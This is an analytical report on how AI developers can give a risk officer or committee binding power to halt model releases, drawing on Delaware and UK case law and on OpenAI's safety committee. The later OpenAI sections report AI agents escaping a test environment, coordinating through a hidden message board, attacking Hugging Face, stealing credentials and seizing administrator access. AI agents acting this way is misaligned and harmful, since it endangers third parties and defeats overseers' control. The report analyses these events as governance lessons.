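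A release veto could make matters worse, because the engineers' repair is itself a new version of the model and has to pass the gate. A three-day review would leave customers with the dangerous model for three more days. The gate needs an exception for changes that only reduce what a model can do or who can use it. Switching off the model's ability to run code should qualify, but retraining it shouldn't, because retraining can change its behaviour in other ways.

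After a launch, the model stays in use during any delay, so waiting for a complete evidence file and a committee meeting favours keeping it running. The illustrative charter in the previous section therefore let a withdrawal take effect unless the chief executive objected. If the chief executive objected, the committee had only 24 hours to decide.

A sudden withdrawal can hurt people too. A hospital may have built its appointment system around the model, and a customer's contract may promise months of notice before a model is withdrawn. The officer therefore needs smaller measures than a full shutdown, such as disabling one function, restricting new customers or moving everyone back to the previous version. The company can only go back if it keeps the earlier version ready to run, which costs money, and its contracts have to allow emergency changes without notice. It should write both requirements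 into the gate before launch, when the product team still wants the officer's approval.

When a bank's position already exceeds its risk limits, the EBA draft gives the risk function less power than an AI risk officer would need. The function independently compares the cost of closing, reducing or hedging the position with the potential cost of keeping it, and recommends a remedy. It reports material breaches directly to the supervising directors and should play a key part in ensuring that someone at the right level decides on its recommendation. An AI risk officer should be able to act first and have the committee review the decision afterwards, because a model that breaks into servers harms people who never agreed to the risk, whereas a bank itself bears most of any loss caused by waiting.

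## Whether a board can lawfully give an executive a binding veto

Under section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages a company's business and affairs, or directs the people who manage them, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. A role charter is neither a statute nor a certificate of incorporation, even after the directors ratify it, so it probably can't bind the board that adopted it, though it can bind the chief executive.

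### A veto over the chief executive

The statute leaves officers' duties to the bylaws or a board resolution, so a chief executive's power to launch products comes from the bylaws and the board. A board that requires the AI risk officer's consent before a release is dividing its own power between that officer and the chief executive, much as companies do when they require the finance chief to sign large payments.

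A board that gives an executive a binding veto must be able to take it back. Section 122(5) of the Delaware Code lets a company appoint officers and agents, but any authority it gives them remains subject to section 141(a). In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, Laster (2024) reviews the cases on this point. In 1992 a Delaware judge rejected a challenge to a contract that let an outside firm manage a company's investments, because the directors could cancel it at any time. In 1997 another judge let a shareholder challenge a contract that gave an outside firm control of a casino, its owner's only asset. The directors could not end that contract unless a lawyer first advised that keeping it would breach their duties, so the lawyer's judgement had replaced theirs. A charter that let directors lift an officer's block only after an outside tester had certified the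 model would have the same weakness.

A board cannot delegate some decisions to its officers. In 1969 a court struck down a resolution that let a company's president and secretary decide whether to sell all its assets, and on what terms, as long as they got a minimum price. Delaware's statute requires the board to approve a sale of that kind. It does not require board approval for product launches, so a board can leave those decisions to its officers.

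### Boards that tie their own hands

A charter might instead forbid anyone, including the board, to release a model the officer has blocked. Delaware judges have been striking down arrangements like this since *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956). In that case, six shareholders could choose eight directors, a majority of the board. Their agreement required all eight to vote the same way if seven of the eight agreed on a question. Otherwise, an arbitrator would decide. One of the shareholders, Ralph Davies, was also a director and had promised to vote as instructed. The others promised to help remove any director who disobeyed.

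Chancellor Seitz held that the voting arrangement was unlawful because it took from directors "their duty to use their own best judgment on management matters". He applied this both to Davies, who had promised directly, and to the directors who only risked losing their seats. The state's Supreme Court later invalidated the whole agreement for a different reason, but it has repeatedly endorsed Seitz's test. Directors who promise to accept an AI risk officer's decision are in the same position as Davies. A clause requiring directors to resign if they override the officer would probably fail too.

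Courts are more tolerant when the board can still overrule an executive but the company may have to pay for it. In *Grimes v. Donald*, a chief executive's contract let him leave with up to $20 million if he decided in good faith that the board had unreasonably interfered with his management. A shareholder argued that the directors had given up their power to supervise him. Chancellor Allen, who wrote the Caremark opinion, called the clause "troubling" and "ill-conceived" but dismissed the claim. The Delaware Supreme Court agreed in 1996, reasoning that every business decision limits later ones, just as a board that decides to make bricks is less free to make bottles.

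An AI risk officer's contract could therefore promise a payment if the directors remove the officer's veto. The payment can't be so large that the directors would never remove it. In 2023 a judge let a challenge proceed against a contract that would have given a chief executive as much as $1 billion if shareholders replaced two directors. At a developer valued in the hundreds of billions, a payment of $20 million would be lawful but would hardly deter the directors. Paying the officer for each override would be a mistake, because the officer could earn the money by blocking a safe model that the directors would then approve.

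A binding veto may be invalid even if it restricts the board on only one subject. In *Quickturn v. Shapiro* (1998), a board resisting a hostile takeover adopted a defence that would make buying the company extremely expensive. Shareholders could elect new directors, but for six months the new board could not remove the defence to make a deal with the bidder. The Delaware Supreme Court held this restriction invalid, although it was narrow and temporary, because selling the company was too important a subject on which to limit the board's power. Releasing models is arguably just as important to a company that sells little else. A veto over a furniture shop's chatbot might survive, since it would hardly limit the directors' management of the business.

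Under *Quickturn*, new directors would also be free to withdraw any veto granted outside the certificate, so a founder who controls most of the votes could replace the board with directors who would end the officer's power.

The three-day hold suggested in the previous section, which only the officer could lift, needs similar care. A judge might consider three days too short to matter. But if the directors met during the hold and voted to release the model, they could argue that the hold had never bound them. The hold reliably stops the chief executive, but it stops the board only if the directors choose to respect it.

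### The Moelis case and its appeal

Ken Moelis founded an investment bank and took it public in 2014. The day before trading began, the company signed an agreement requiring his written approval for eighteen kinds of board action, including large borrowings, the annual budget, senior appointments and a change of name. The agreement also let him choose a majority of the directors and put a proportionate number of his choices on every committee. A shareholder sued nearly nine years later.

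Laster began by asking whether the Moelis agreement was an ordinary commercial contract or a governance agreement. Commercial contracts often limit boards, and section 141(a) does not apply to them. If it was a governance agreement, he would apply Seitz's test. Signs of a governance agreement include a counterparty inside the company, no underlying commercial exchange, and no easy way for the company to end it. He thought the Moelis agreement looked like "something a law professor dreamed up" to illustrate a violation. An AI risk officer's role charter would also be an easy case, because its purpose is to allocate power inside the company.

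The company argued that Moelis had only vetoes, so the board could still exercise its own powers. Laster replied by quoting the legal scholar Stephen Bainbridge: "the power to review is the power to decide". Laster ruled against the eighteen approval rights taken together and left open whether a smaller set might be lawful. An officer's veto over releases would be much narrower than those eighteen rights, although *Quickturn* suggests that it could still be unlawful.

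The Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's ruling on 20 January 2026 because the shareholder had sued too late (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, 2026). It did not address whether the provisions were valid (Debevoise, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis*, 2026). *Quickturn* and the Supreme Court's other decisions still stand.

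The appeal depended on whether the Moelis provisions were void or voidable. A void act never has legal effect, however late the challenge, while a voidable act stands unless someone challenges it in time. According to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred*, the court classed the provisions as voidable at most, and the shareholder's time to sue began when the company adopted them.

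An officer's veto of doubtful legality could therefore last for years if nobody sued. But directors who wanted to escape it might not have to sue. In *Chapin v. Benwood Foundation* (1979), a foundation's trustees had agreed in advance who would succeed each of them. Three of the four later voted to cancel the agreement, and the trustees then asked a court to confirm that it had never bound them, which the court did. A board that overrode its AI risk officer could likewise argue that the charter it had ratified never bound it.

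### Section 122(18) and contracts with stockholders

Delaware's legislature responded to Laster's ruling before the appeal by adding section 122(18). The governor signed it on 17 July 2024, according to Law360's *How Del. High Court's Moelis Reversal Fits Into DExit Debate*. The section lets a company make contracts with current or prospective stockholders despite section 141(a). The company can promise not to take certain actions, or to take them only with the consent of named people. The board must set the minimum that the stockholder gives in return, either money or an agreement to do something. The contract can't do anything that the company's certificate forbids or that Delaware law would not allow in a certificate.

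Section 122(18) covers contracts with stockholders "in its or their capacity as such". An AI risk officer usually owns shares as part of their pay, so a company might try to give the officer a veto as a stockholder. But the officer would have the veto because of the job and would presumably lose it on leaving. A judge could reasonably treat the contract as an employment term, which section 122(18) does not cover. Section 122(5) supports that reading, because it keeps powers given to officers subject to section 141(a).

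A company may be able to get around this by promising an investor that it will release no model without the AI risk officer's approval. The investor has to own shares, but the officer does not. The promise would probably bind the board, but the investor would hold the right to enforce it, and the officer could do nothing if the investor waived it. An investor who bought shares to profit from new models might readily do so, so a nonprofit with a safety mission and a few shares would be a better choice.

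### Six routes to a firmer veto

A company can establish a veto in several ways, and those that are harder to undo also take more effort to set up. The exception is a board committee, which is no harder to undo than a resolution.

| Route | Can it bind the full board? | Who can undo it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution, including a ratified role charter | No | A majority of directors at a meeting, or all of them in writing | The same day |
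| Bylaw | Only on procedure | Stockholders, and usually the board | The same day, if the board has the power |
| Board committee under section 141(c) | No | A majority of directors at a meeting, or all of them in writing | The same day |
| Provision in the certificate of incorporation | Yes | The board and then the stockholders | Weeks at a listed company, possibly a day under a controlling founder |
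| Special class of shares | Yes | Usually nobody without the holder's agreement | As fast as the holder agrees |
| Contract with a nonprofit or trust | Yes, if the contract is valid | Both parties, or the company by breaking it | As fast as the other party agrees, or after a court fight |

A board resolution is the weakest basis for a veto, partly because the board can dismiss the officer as quickly as it can repeal the veto. In 2026 Laster upheld the dismissal of Arthur Demoulas, chief executive of a family-owned supermarket company. According to Goodwin (2026), Laster rejected a general rule that a board must warn a chief executive who is also a director in time to block the dismissal. An AI risk officer without a board seat has even less claim to a warning. Judges can also ask whether directors used a lawful power in good faith. If a board repealed the veto on Saturday to allow a launch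 on Monday, the minutes should show what the officer had told the directors.

Bylaws are useful as long as they deal with procedure. The Delaware Supreme Court held in 2008 that a bylaw may regulate how directors make decisions but not what they decide. A bylaw could therefore require the board to read the officer's opinion and wait a day before voting, but could not require it to agree with the officer.

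The statute also lets a bylaw require more than a simple majority for a board vote, so a bylaw could require three-quarters of the directors present to lift a block. A resolution can set a higher threshold for a committee, but not for the full board. Directors who have the power to amend the bylaws might repeal the rule first, so the bylaw should require the same vote for its own repeal.

A board committee can exercise almost all the board's power, but only directors can sit on it, so an AI risk officer would need a board seat. Since a committee may have just one member, a board could make the officer a director and the sole member of a release committee. The other directors could dissolve the committee at any time, but only stockholders could remove the officer from the board. The officer would not be an independent director, and the committee would have no other member to question a bad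 decision.

A board can also leave the chief executive's allies off the committee. Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds CEO Termination Under the Business Judgment Rule* reports that the judge in the Demoulas case accepted a committee that excluded one of the chief executive's allies on the board, because the other directors had a rational basis for the exclusion. They believed the ally would pass information to the chief executive.

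The certificate of incorporation is the most direct way to bind the board, because section 141(a) expressly allows it. Laster cites a 1966 decision, *Lehrman v. Cohen*, that upheld a provision letting an executive, the general counsel, break deadlocks between a Delaware company's directors. A certificate can also give one director more votes than the others, so an AI risk officer with a board seat could have enough votes to stop a release.

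Founders can add such a provision most easily at the start. The Delaware Code lets a company amend its certificate without a stockholder vote until it has received payment for any shares. Later amendments normally need the board's approval and then a majority of the outstanding votes. At a listed company, that means a stockholder meeting and a public explanation. A private company's controlling founder may be able to sign a written consent instead, so the provision can be removed in a day unless the certificate requires a larger majority to change it.

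A veto granted in the certificate of incorporation is also ineffective if the board can freely dismiss the officer who holds it. The directors could appoint a replacement who would approve the launch, without amending the certificate. The certificate therefore has to protect the officer's job as well as the veto, for example by requiring an independent committee's consent to a dismissal.

A special share avoids some of these problems because its owner does not have to work for the company. The certificate can give the share a right to block releases or to elect some of the directors. Laster notes that one "golden share" can be enough, and that a board can issue it without another stockholder vote if the certificate already lets the board create new preferred stock. Stockholders generally can't remove the share's rights without its owner's consent. Anthropic's trust uses a special class of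 stock to elect directors. If the AI risk officer owned the share personally, the certificate would have to provide for its return when the officer left.

A contract with a separate nonprofit or trust is safest when that body also owns stock, because section 122(18) then applies. Without stock, the contract's validity depends on whether a judge treats it as a commercial contract or a governance arrangement. A research institute that licenses a safety tool to a developer, on condition that the developer passes certain tests before each release, has a commercial reason for the condition, but a bare right to approve releases has no such reason behind it. If the contract is valid, the outside body can ask a court to stop a launch, provided it learns of the launch in time. The next section examines the approval right held by OpenAI's nonprofit.

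### The UK position

UK law gives directors more room to bind themselves. Section 173 of the Companies Act 2006 requires them to exercise independent judgement, but they do not breach this duty by following an agreement the company has properly entered into, or by acting as its constitution authorises. Directors must still agree to any restriction in good faith and for the company's benefit, but they can then keep to it even if they would later decide differently.

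A UK company can put an AI risk officer's veto in a contract or in its articles of association, the document that sets out its internal rules. Changing the articles normally takes 75% of the shareholders' votes, while changing a Delaware company's certificate of incorporation usually takes only a majority. If the directors delegate the power by resolution, they can generally withdraw it, as directors can in Delaware.

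A binding executive veto may be unwise even where it is lawful, because directors who give up the final decision remain answerable for overseeing the company but have less power to correct a mistake. Where the risks are significant, Legal 500 advises UK boards to keep a veto over both the introduction and the continued use of an AI system. An officer's veto fits that advice if the directors can overrule it and can also block a system themselves.

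### What the officer takes on

A veto makes it harder for an officer to claim that someone else was responsible for a dangerous release. Delaware officers owe a duty of oversight within their own areas of the business, and the veto puts releases in the officer's area. If the officer sees an alarming test result but lets the launch go ahead to avoid an argument, shareholders could cite the unused veto as evidence that the officer knowingly ignored the danger.

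An officer faces more legal risk from carelessness than the directors do. Since 2022 Delaware has let companies give certain senior officers the protection from damages that many already gave their directors, but the officers' protection does not cover suits brought on the company's behalf, as most oversight claims are. The statute also protects directors who rely in good faith on an officer's report. If an officer carelessly approves a model and the directors rely on that approval in good faith, the officer could be liable when they are not.

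The company can reduce this exposure by paying for the officer's legal defence and buying liability insurance. The role charter should require both, and the cover should continue after the officer leaves. Without these protections, a sensible officer might refuse the job, or block every doubtful model to protect their own savings.

The officer also has to accept a valid override. If the board votes to release the model, the officer can record an objection, resign or report a legal violation to a regulator. Locking the engineers out of the model to prevent its release would probably breach the officer's duties to the company.

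### The legal answer

A Delaware board can lawfully give an AI risk officer, by ordinary resolution, a veto that the chief executive can't overturn. It probably can't give the officer a veto over the board itself by resolution, bylaw or employment contract. That requires a provision in the company's certificate of incorporation, such as one creating a special share, or a valid contract with a stockholder.

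## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and its power to halt releases

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the power to halt a release. Its members are directors of the nonprofit that controls the company selling ChatGPT. OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, six months after an earlier nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, who was reinstated within days.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

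OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a commercial arm in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled that arm, and the investors, the largest of which was Microsoft, had no vote in choosing directors. Formally, the directors could put safety ahead of profit.

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Helen Toner, who studies AI policy; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many employees also had money at stake, because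 they expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the staff could leave and Microsoft was ready to employ them. If most employees had gone, the research would have continued inside a company with no duty to OpenAI's mission, and the nonprofit would have controlled very little. Staff would accept a block on a single launch much more easily. Few would resign over a month's delay, so directors can use the power to block launches more than once.

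In May 2024, Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that Altman had withheld information from the board for years. She said the directors learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, and that Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could hardly tell how well those processes worked. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), gives an example. In late 2022, Altman told the board that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. A director also learned from an employee in a hallway that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval.

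Bret Taylor, the new chair, responded to Toner's interview by saying he was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject. He cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had concluded that Altman's dismissal came from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Toner's complaint was mostly that the directors could not rely on what Altman told them, and directors in that position can't judge whether a product is safe. She and McCauley argued in *The Economist* that month that AI companies cannot be relied on to govern themselves under the pressure of profit, and that governments should regulate them.

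### A committee without the chief executive

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had together led a research team on controlling future AI systems, had left the company two weeks earlier. Leike complained publicly that safety had lost out to "shiny products". The committee's first job was to review OpenAI's safety processes over 90 days and make recommendations to the full board. Its first members were Taylor, D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Altman, who was therefore helping to review the company he ran.

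In September 2024 the board turned the committee into an independent oversight committee, and Altman left it. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and had joined the board a month earlier, became chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, and the fourth member was Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the US National Security Agency. Management would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and the committee could delay a launch until management had dealt with its concerns. The board set out the committee's authority in a written consent dated 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published.

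Within months, a proposed restructuring threatened this arrangement. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) should run the business, while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable work in health, education and science. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by campaigners who opposed the plan, including a former OpenAI employee, the nonprofit would have had no more control than any minority shareholder. Two state attorneys general supervise the charity: Kathy Jennings in Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta in California, where it operates. Under pressure from both, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, and in October 2025 the attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead in return for a list of commitments.

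### What the October 2025 agreements give the committee

The most detailed published text is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed. These are the paragraphs that concern the committee:

| Paragraph | What OpenAI agreed |
|---|---|
| 8 | The company's certificate of incorporation makes its directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not stockholders' financial interests. The rule extends to all the committee's decisions |
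| 9 | The committee belongs to the nonprofit. A contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security |
| 10 | The committee's chair is not a director of the company but may attend all its board and committee meetings. The chair receives whatever the company regularly shares with its directors, and anything further it shares with them on safety |
| 11 | The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds |
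| 13 | The company gives the nonprofit the staff, models and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides |
| 14 | Within a year, a second director will sit only on the nonprofit's board |

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) shows that the commitments Jennings obtained are nearly the same. Under Delaware law she represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". Unlike with most corporate vetoes, a public official can therefore act if the committee fails to use its power. If the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, Jennings or Bonta could in principle go to court over it.

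Paragraph 11 lets the committee stop the release of a model that passes every test, a power that an earlier section recommended for an AI risk officer.

The mission-only rule is stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, who must balance a public purpose against stockholders' interests. If a two-month delay would cost OpenAI a billion dollars in sales, the committee cannot count that loss as a reason to launch. Competition can still be a reason to hurry, because the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely argue that humanity would be worse off if a less careful rival got there first. However, OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles that the company must use in pursuing its mission, contains a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building such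 a system first. Not For Private Gain notes that this promise is missing from the certificate of incorporation, so the promise does not bind the company in the same way.

The arrangement is fairly robust legally, since the company's board can't cancel the committee's veto just by passing a resolution. It combines several of the routes to a firm veto described in the previous section. The mission-only rule is in the certificate, where Delaware law allows limits on a board. The approval right is in a contract with the nonprofit, which owns Class N stock, a special class with the sole power to appoint the company's directors and a power to remove them.

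The nonprofit's board might be able to change the committee's power to halt releases, because that power comes from the board's written consent and a board can normally rewrite what it has delegated. The memorandum requires advance notice to California of any material change to the committee's authority but does not say how far in advance. It requires 21 days' notice for other changes, such as a sale of control. Two days' notice before a launch might therefore be enough for a change to the committee's authority.

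Paragraph 10 only partly addresses the problem Toner described. It entitles Kolter to the information the company's directors receive, which doesn't help if management tells neither board that something has gone wrong. Paragraph 13 could help more because it entitles the nonprofit to people and access of its own, but the nonprofit has to ask for them.

### The layers below the committee

Most release decisions start with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it must do when it finds them. The April 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up its own development. A model rated "High" in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them during development.

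Staff test a model and write up the results. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of senior safety staff, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or an appointee decides, and can accept the remaining risk. The Safety and Security Committee oversees this process, and the board may reverse the decision.

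The advisory group has at most a right to be consulted, and management has the final say unless the committee steps in. Under the Framework, a release can therefore go ahead if the committee is silent, while an "effective approval right" sounds as if the committee has to agree first. The contract between the nonprofit and the company would show which is correct, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

The April 2025 edition also made the competitive argument written policy by letting OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announced the change.

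OpenAI had published no later edition of the Framework by early September 2026, according to an assessment by Not For Private Gain (2026). The Framework calls for a review at least once a year, but the text still predated the restructuring and left out the committee's power to halt releases. In May 2026 OpenAI had added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. The campaigners consider it weaker because it mostly covers models released to customers and drops the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level. However, the newer document is the one with legal force, because a developer that breaks its own published framework under SB 53 can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If OpenAI broke the older one, it would risk embarrassment rather than a fine.

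The delay in updating the Framework mattered on 1 September, when OpenAI classed a model called Astra as its first with Critical hacking ability. The Framework had always left the safeguards for Critical models to a future edition. OpenAI had promised on 18 August to revise it but had not yet done so, and the safeguards it listed for Astra came from no existing standard. It is unclear whether the revised edition has appeared since. The newest entry on OpenAI's *Safety* page, dated 9 November 2026, is Control Room, which the company describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads.

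### Two formal delays

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit against OpenAI. Elon Musk, one of the company's founders, had sued, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay," Kolter told the court. He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which delayed the models' release. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

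This is worth something. Kolter was under oath, and in October 2025 Robert Weissman, a critic whom The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted, had called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business. Two formal delays are some evidence. (So was the dismissal of Altman, although that lasted only five days.)

The evidence that the committee has delayed releases is thin. Kolter testified in a case where OpenAI had a strong interest in showing that the nonprofit was doing its job. The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether OpenAI changed anything before releasing them. Kolter spoke of requesting a delay, although the committee has the power to order one. A request from a body with that power tends to have the same effect as an order.

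The delays caused by data requests are harder to classify. An earlier section suggested asking whether the model would otherwise have launched on time and whether the chief executive could have refused. On the first question, Kolter says the requests did cause delays. The answer to the second depends on the unpublished contract. If no major model may launch before the committee's final review, each request in effect held the release. If management could have launched anyway, it was choosing to follow advice, and the committee may have made as few as two binding decisions.

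The absence of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has only asked for delays that did little to disrupt their plans. A better test would be a disputed delay to an important launch while a rival was about to release something similar, but no such case is public.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and copied private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face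 found the intruders had reached five customer datasets.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. Not For Private Gain assembles the sequence from the company's own reports and from the press:

- From 12 May, agents working on separate tasks used an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems. A team noticed that month but did not grasp what it meant.
- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a hacking evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required".
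- On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and resumed the evaluations on 7 July.
- The attack took place over a weekend later that month. OpenAI's monitoring of the models' reasoning was not running on these tests, and the company learned what its models had done only after Hugging Face had reported a break-in.

Whether the committee knew about any of this before the attack is not public. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation, which is proper but does not show what the committee knew in June. In September, the Chinese technology site CNMO科技 reported in *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026) that Kolter had made no public comment on the incidents and that OpenAI had not answered media questions about his position.

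The models did their damage during testing, before anyone had proposed releasing the unfinished one, so a veto over releases would not have prevented the damage. The committee's remit includes "model development", and its power to require safeguards probably extends to suspending a test, so it could arguably have kept the evaluations closed on 7 July. But its members are part-time directors, who could have done that only if someone had called them on 4 July. The published commitments don't list events that management must report to the committee between meetings, and the staff who saw the warning signs didn't think them serious enough to stop the test, let alone tell a director.

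In August OpenAI suspended a large share of its work on Astra and similar models until it could move that work to more secure systems. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and began releasing Astra in early September. According to the CNMO科技 report, the committee has the final decision on new models, including Astra. If that is right, the committee allowed the release of OpenAI's first Critical model before the company had written its rules for such models. The committee has not published its reasons, though there may have been good ones, such as the restrictions on who could use Astra's hacking abilities.

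### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

About three weeks later, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Astra's successor, because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

A release gate should produce halts like this one, which put OpenAI at some disadvantage because it was competing hard for customers at the time. It isn't known whether the committee ordered the halt, asked for it, or heard of it after Altman had decided. This matters for future releases because a chief executive can reschedule a model he shelved on his own authority, but needs the committee's agreement to release one it has blocked.

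Executives may also have shelved the model because they expected Kolter to refuse it, in which case the veto worked without anyone using it.

### What the critics say, and OpenAI's replies

The most common complaint is that the two boards overlap. In early September 2026 the nonprofit had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain lists six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo is one of them, because Quora's chatbot service is a large OpenAI customer. He was also one of the committee's four members when Kolter took over.

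The mission-only rule reduces this conflict, since on safety questions a director owes the same duty in both posts. The conflict remains in deciding what counts as a safety question. A military contract, for instance, might be a safety question or ordinary business, and the people who classify it are mostly directors of the company that would earn the money. OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety question, and it isn't known whether the committee reviewed the company's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. Directors who hold both posts must take annual training on their separate duties, provided by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

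After the restructuring, OpenAI's nonprofit held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the company's value rises tenfold within 15 years. Campaigners worry that these financial interests could also bias the committee towards faster releases.

The committee's apparent lack of staff may be the more serious gap. There is no public evidence that anyone works for it full-time. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, for its grants and general operations, and still had no chief executive that September. At the Musk trial, Taylor described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Part-time directors without analysts have to rely largely on management's account of a model, roughly as Toner did in 2022. If the committee has no staff, the nonprofit's board has not insisted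 on any, even though the restructuring gives it the final say on the resources it reasonably needs.

OpenAI has answered these points mostly in general terms. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company called the July attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments, tighter controls on agents and more money for catching misbehaviour early. OpenAI has also published a technical report and let outside researchers publish theirs. These steps could affect whether another attack happens, but they don't show who told the committee what, or when.

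OpenAI's most concrete response to the worry about the committee came on 9 September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies whether models might threaten the people who made them. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. He therefore appears to be the second nonprofit-only director that the agreements required by late October.

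The committee now has a second member with deep technical knowledge, so Kolter's colleagues no longer depend on one person to tell them when a test is inadequate. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked the rest of the world to judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify. The committee has a poor record by that standard so far, because outsiders can verify very little of what it does. It could announce each delay of a model in a short notice without revealing anything dangerous.

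The company's first annual report on progress towards its mission, another of the 2025 commitments, would be an obvious place to do this. Not For Private Gain has asked that the report cover when the committee used its powers, what resources it had and how it learned of the incidents.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Bonta sued the nonprofit and the company in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the Hugging Face attack and others he considers similar. No court has tested its allegations.

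Bonta claims that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment "without proper oversight". He alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies, and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the 80 are OpenAI's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks.

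In the complaint's opening paragraphs, "oversight" mostly means people and software watching a test while it runs. Bonta does not mention the committee there or accuse any director. He has sued under California's unfair business practices and public nuisance laws, not for breach of the 2025 memorandum, although that also sends disputes to the San Francisco court. But the nonprofit is a defendant, and its main remaining function in the business is to oversee safety. If the case reaches discovery, the committee's minutes for May to July 2026 are an obvious thing to request, and would show whether anyone had told its members about the message board.

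OpenAI says Bonta appears to be singling it out over a problem every major AI developer has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The objection has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed models that got into other organisations' systems. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, while the company says it has engaged constructively and will continue to.

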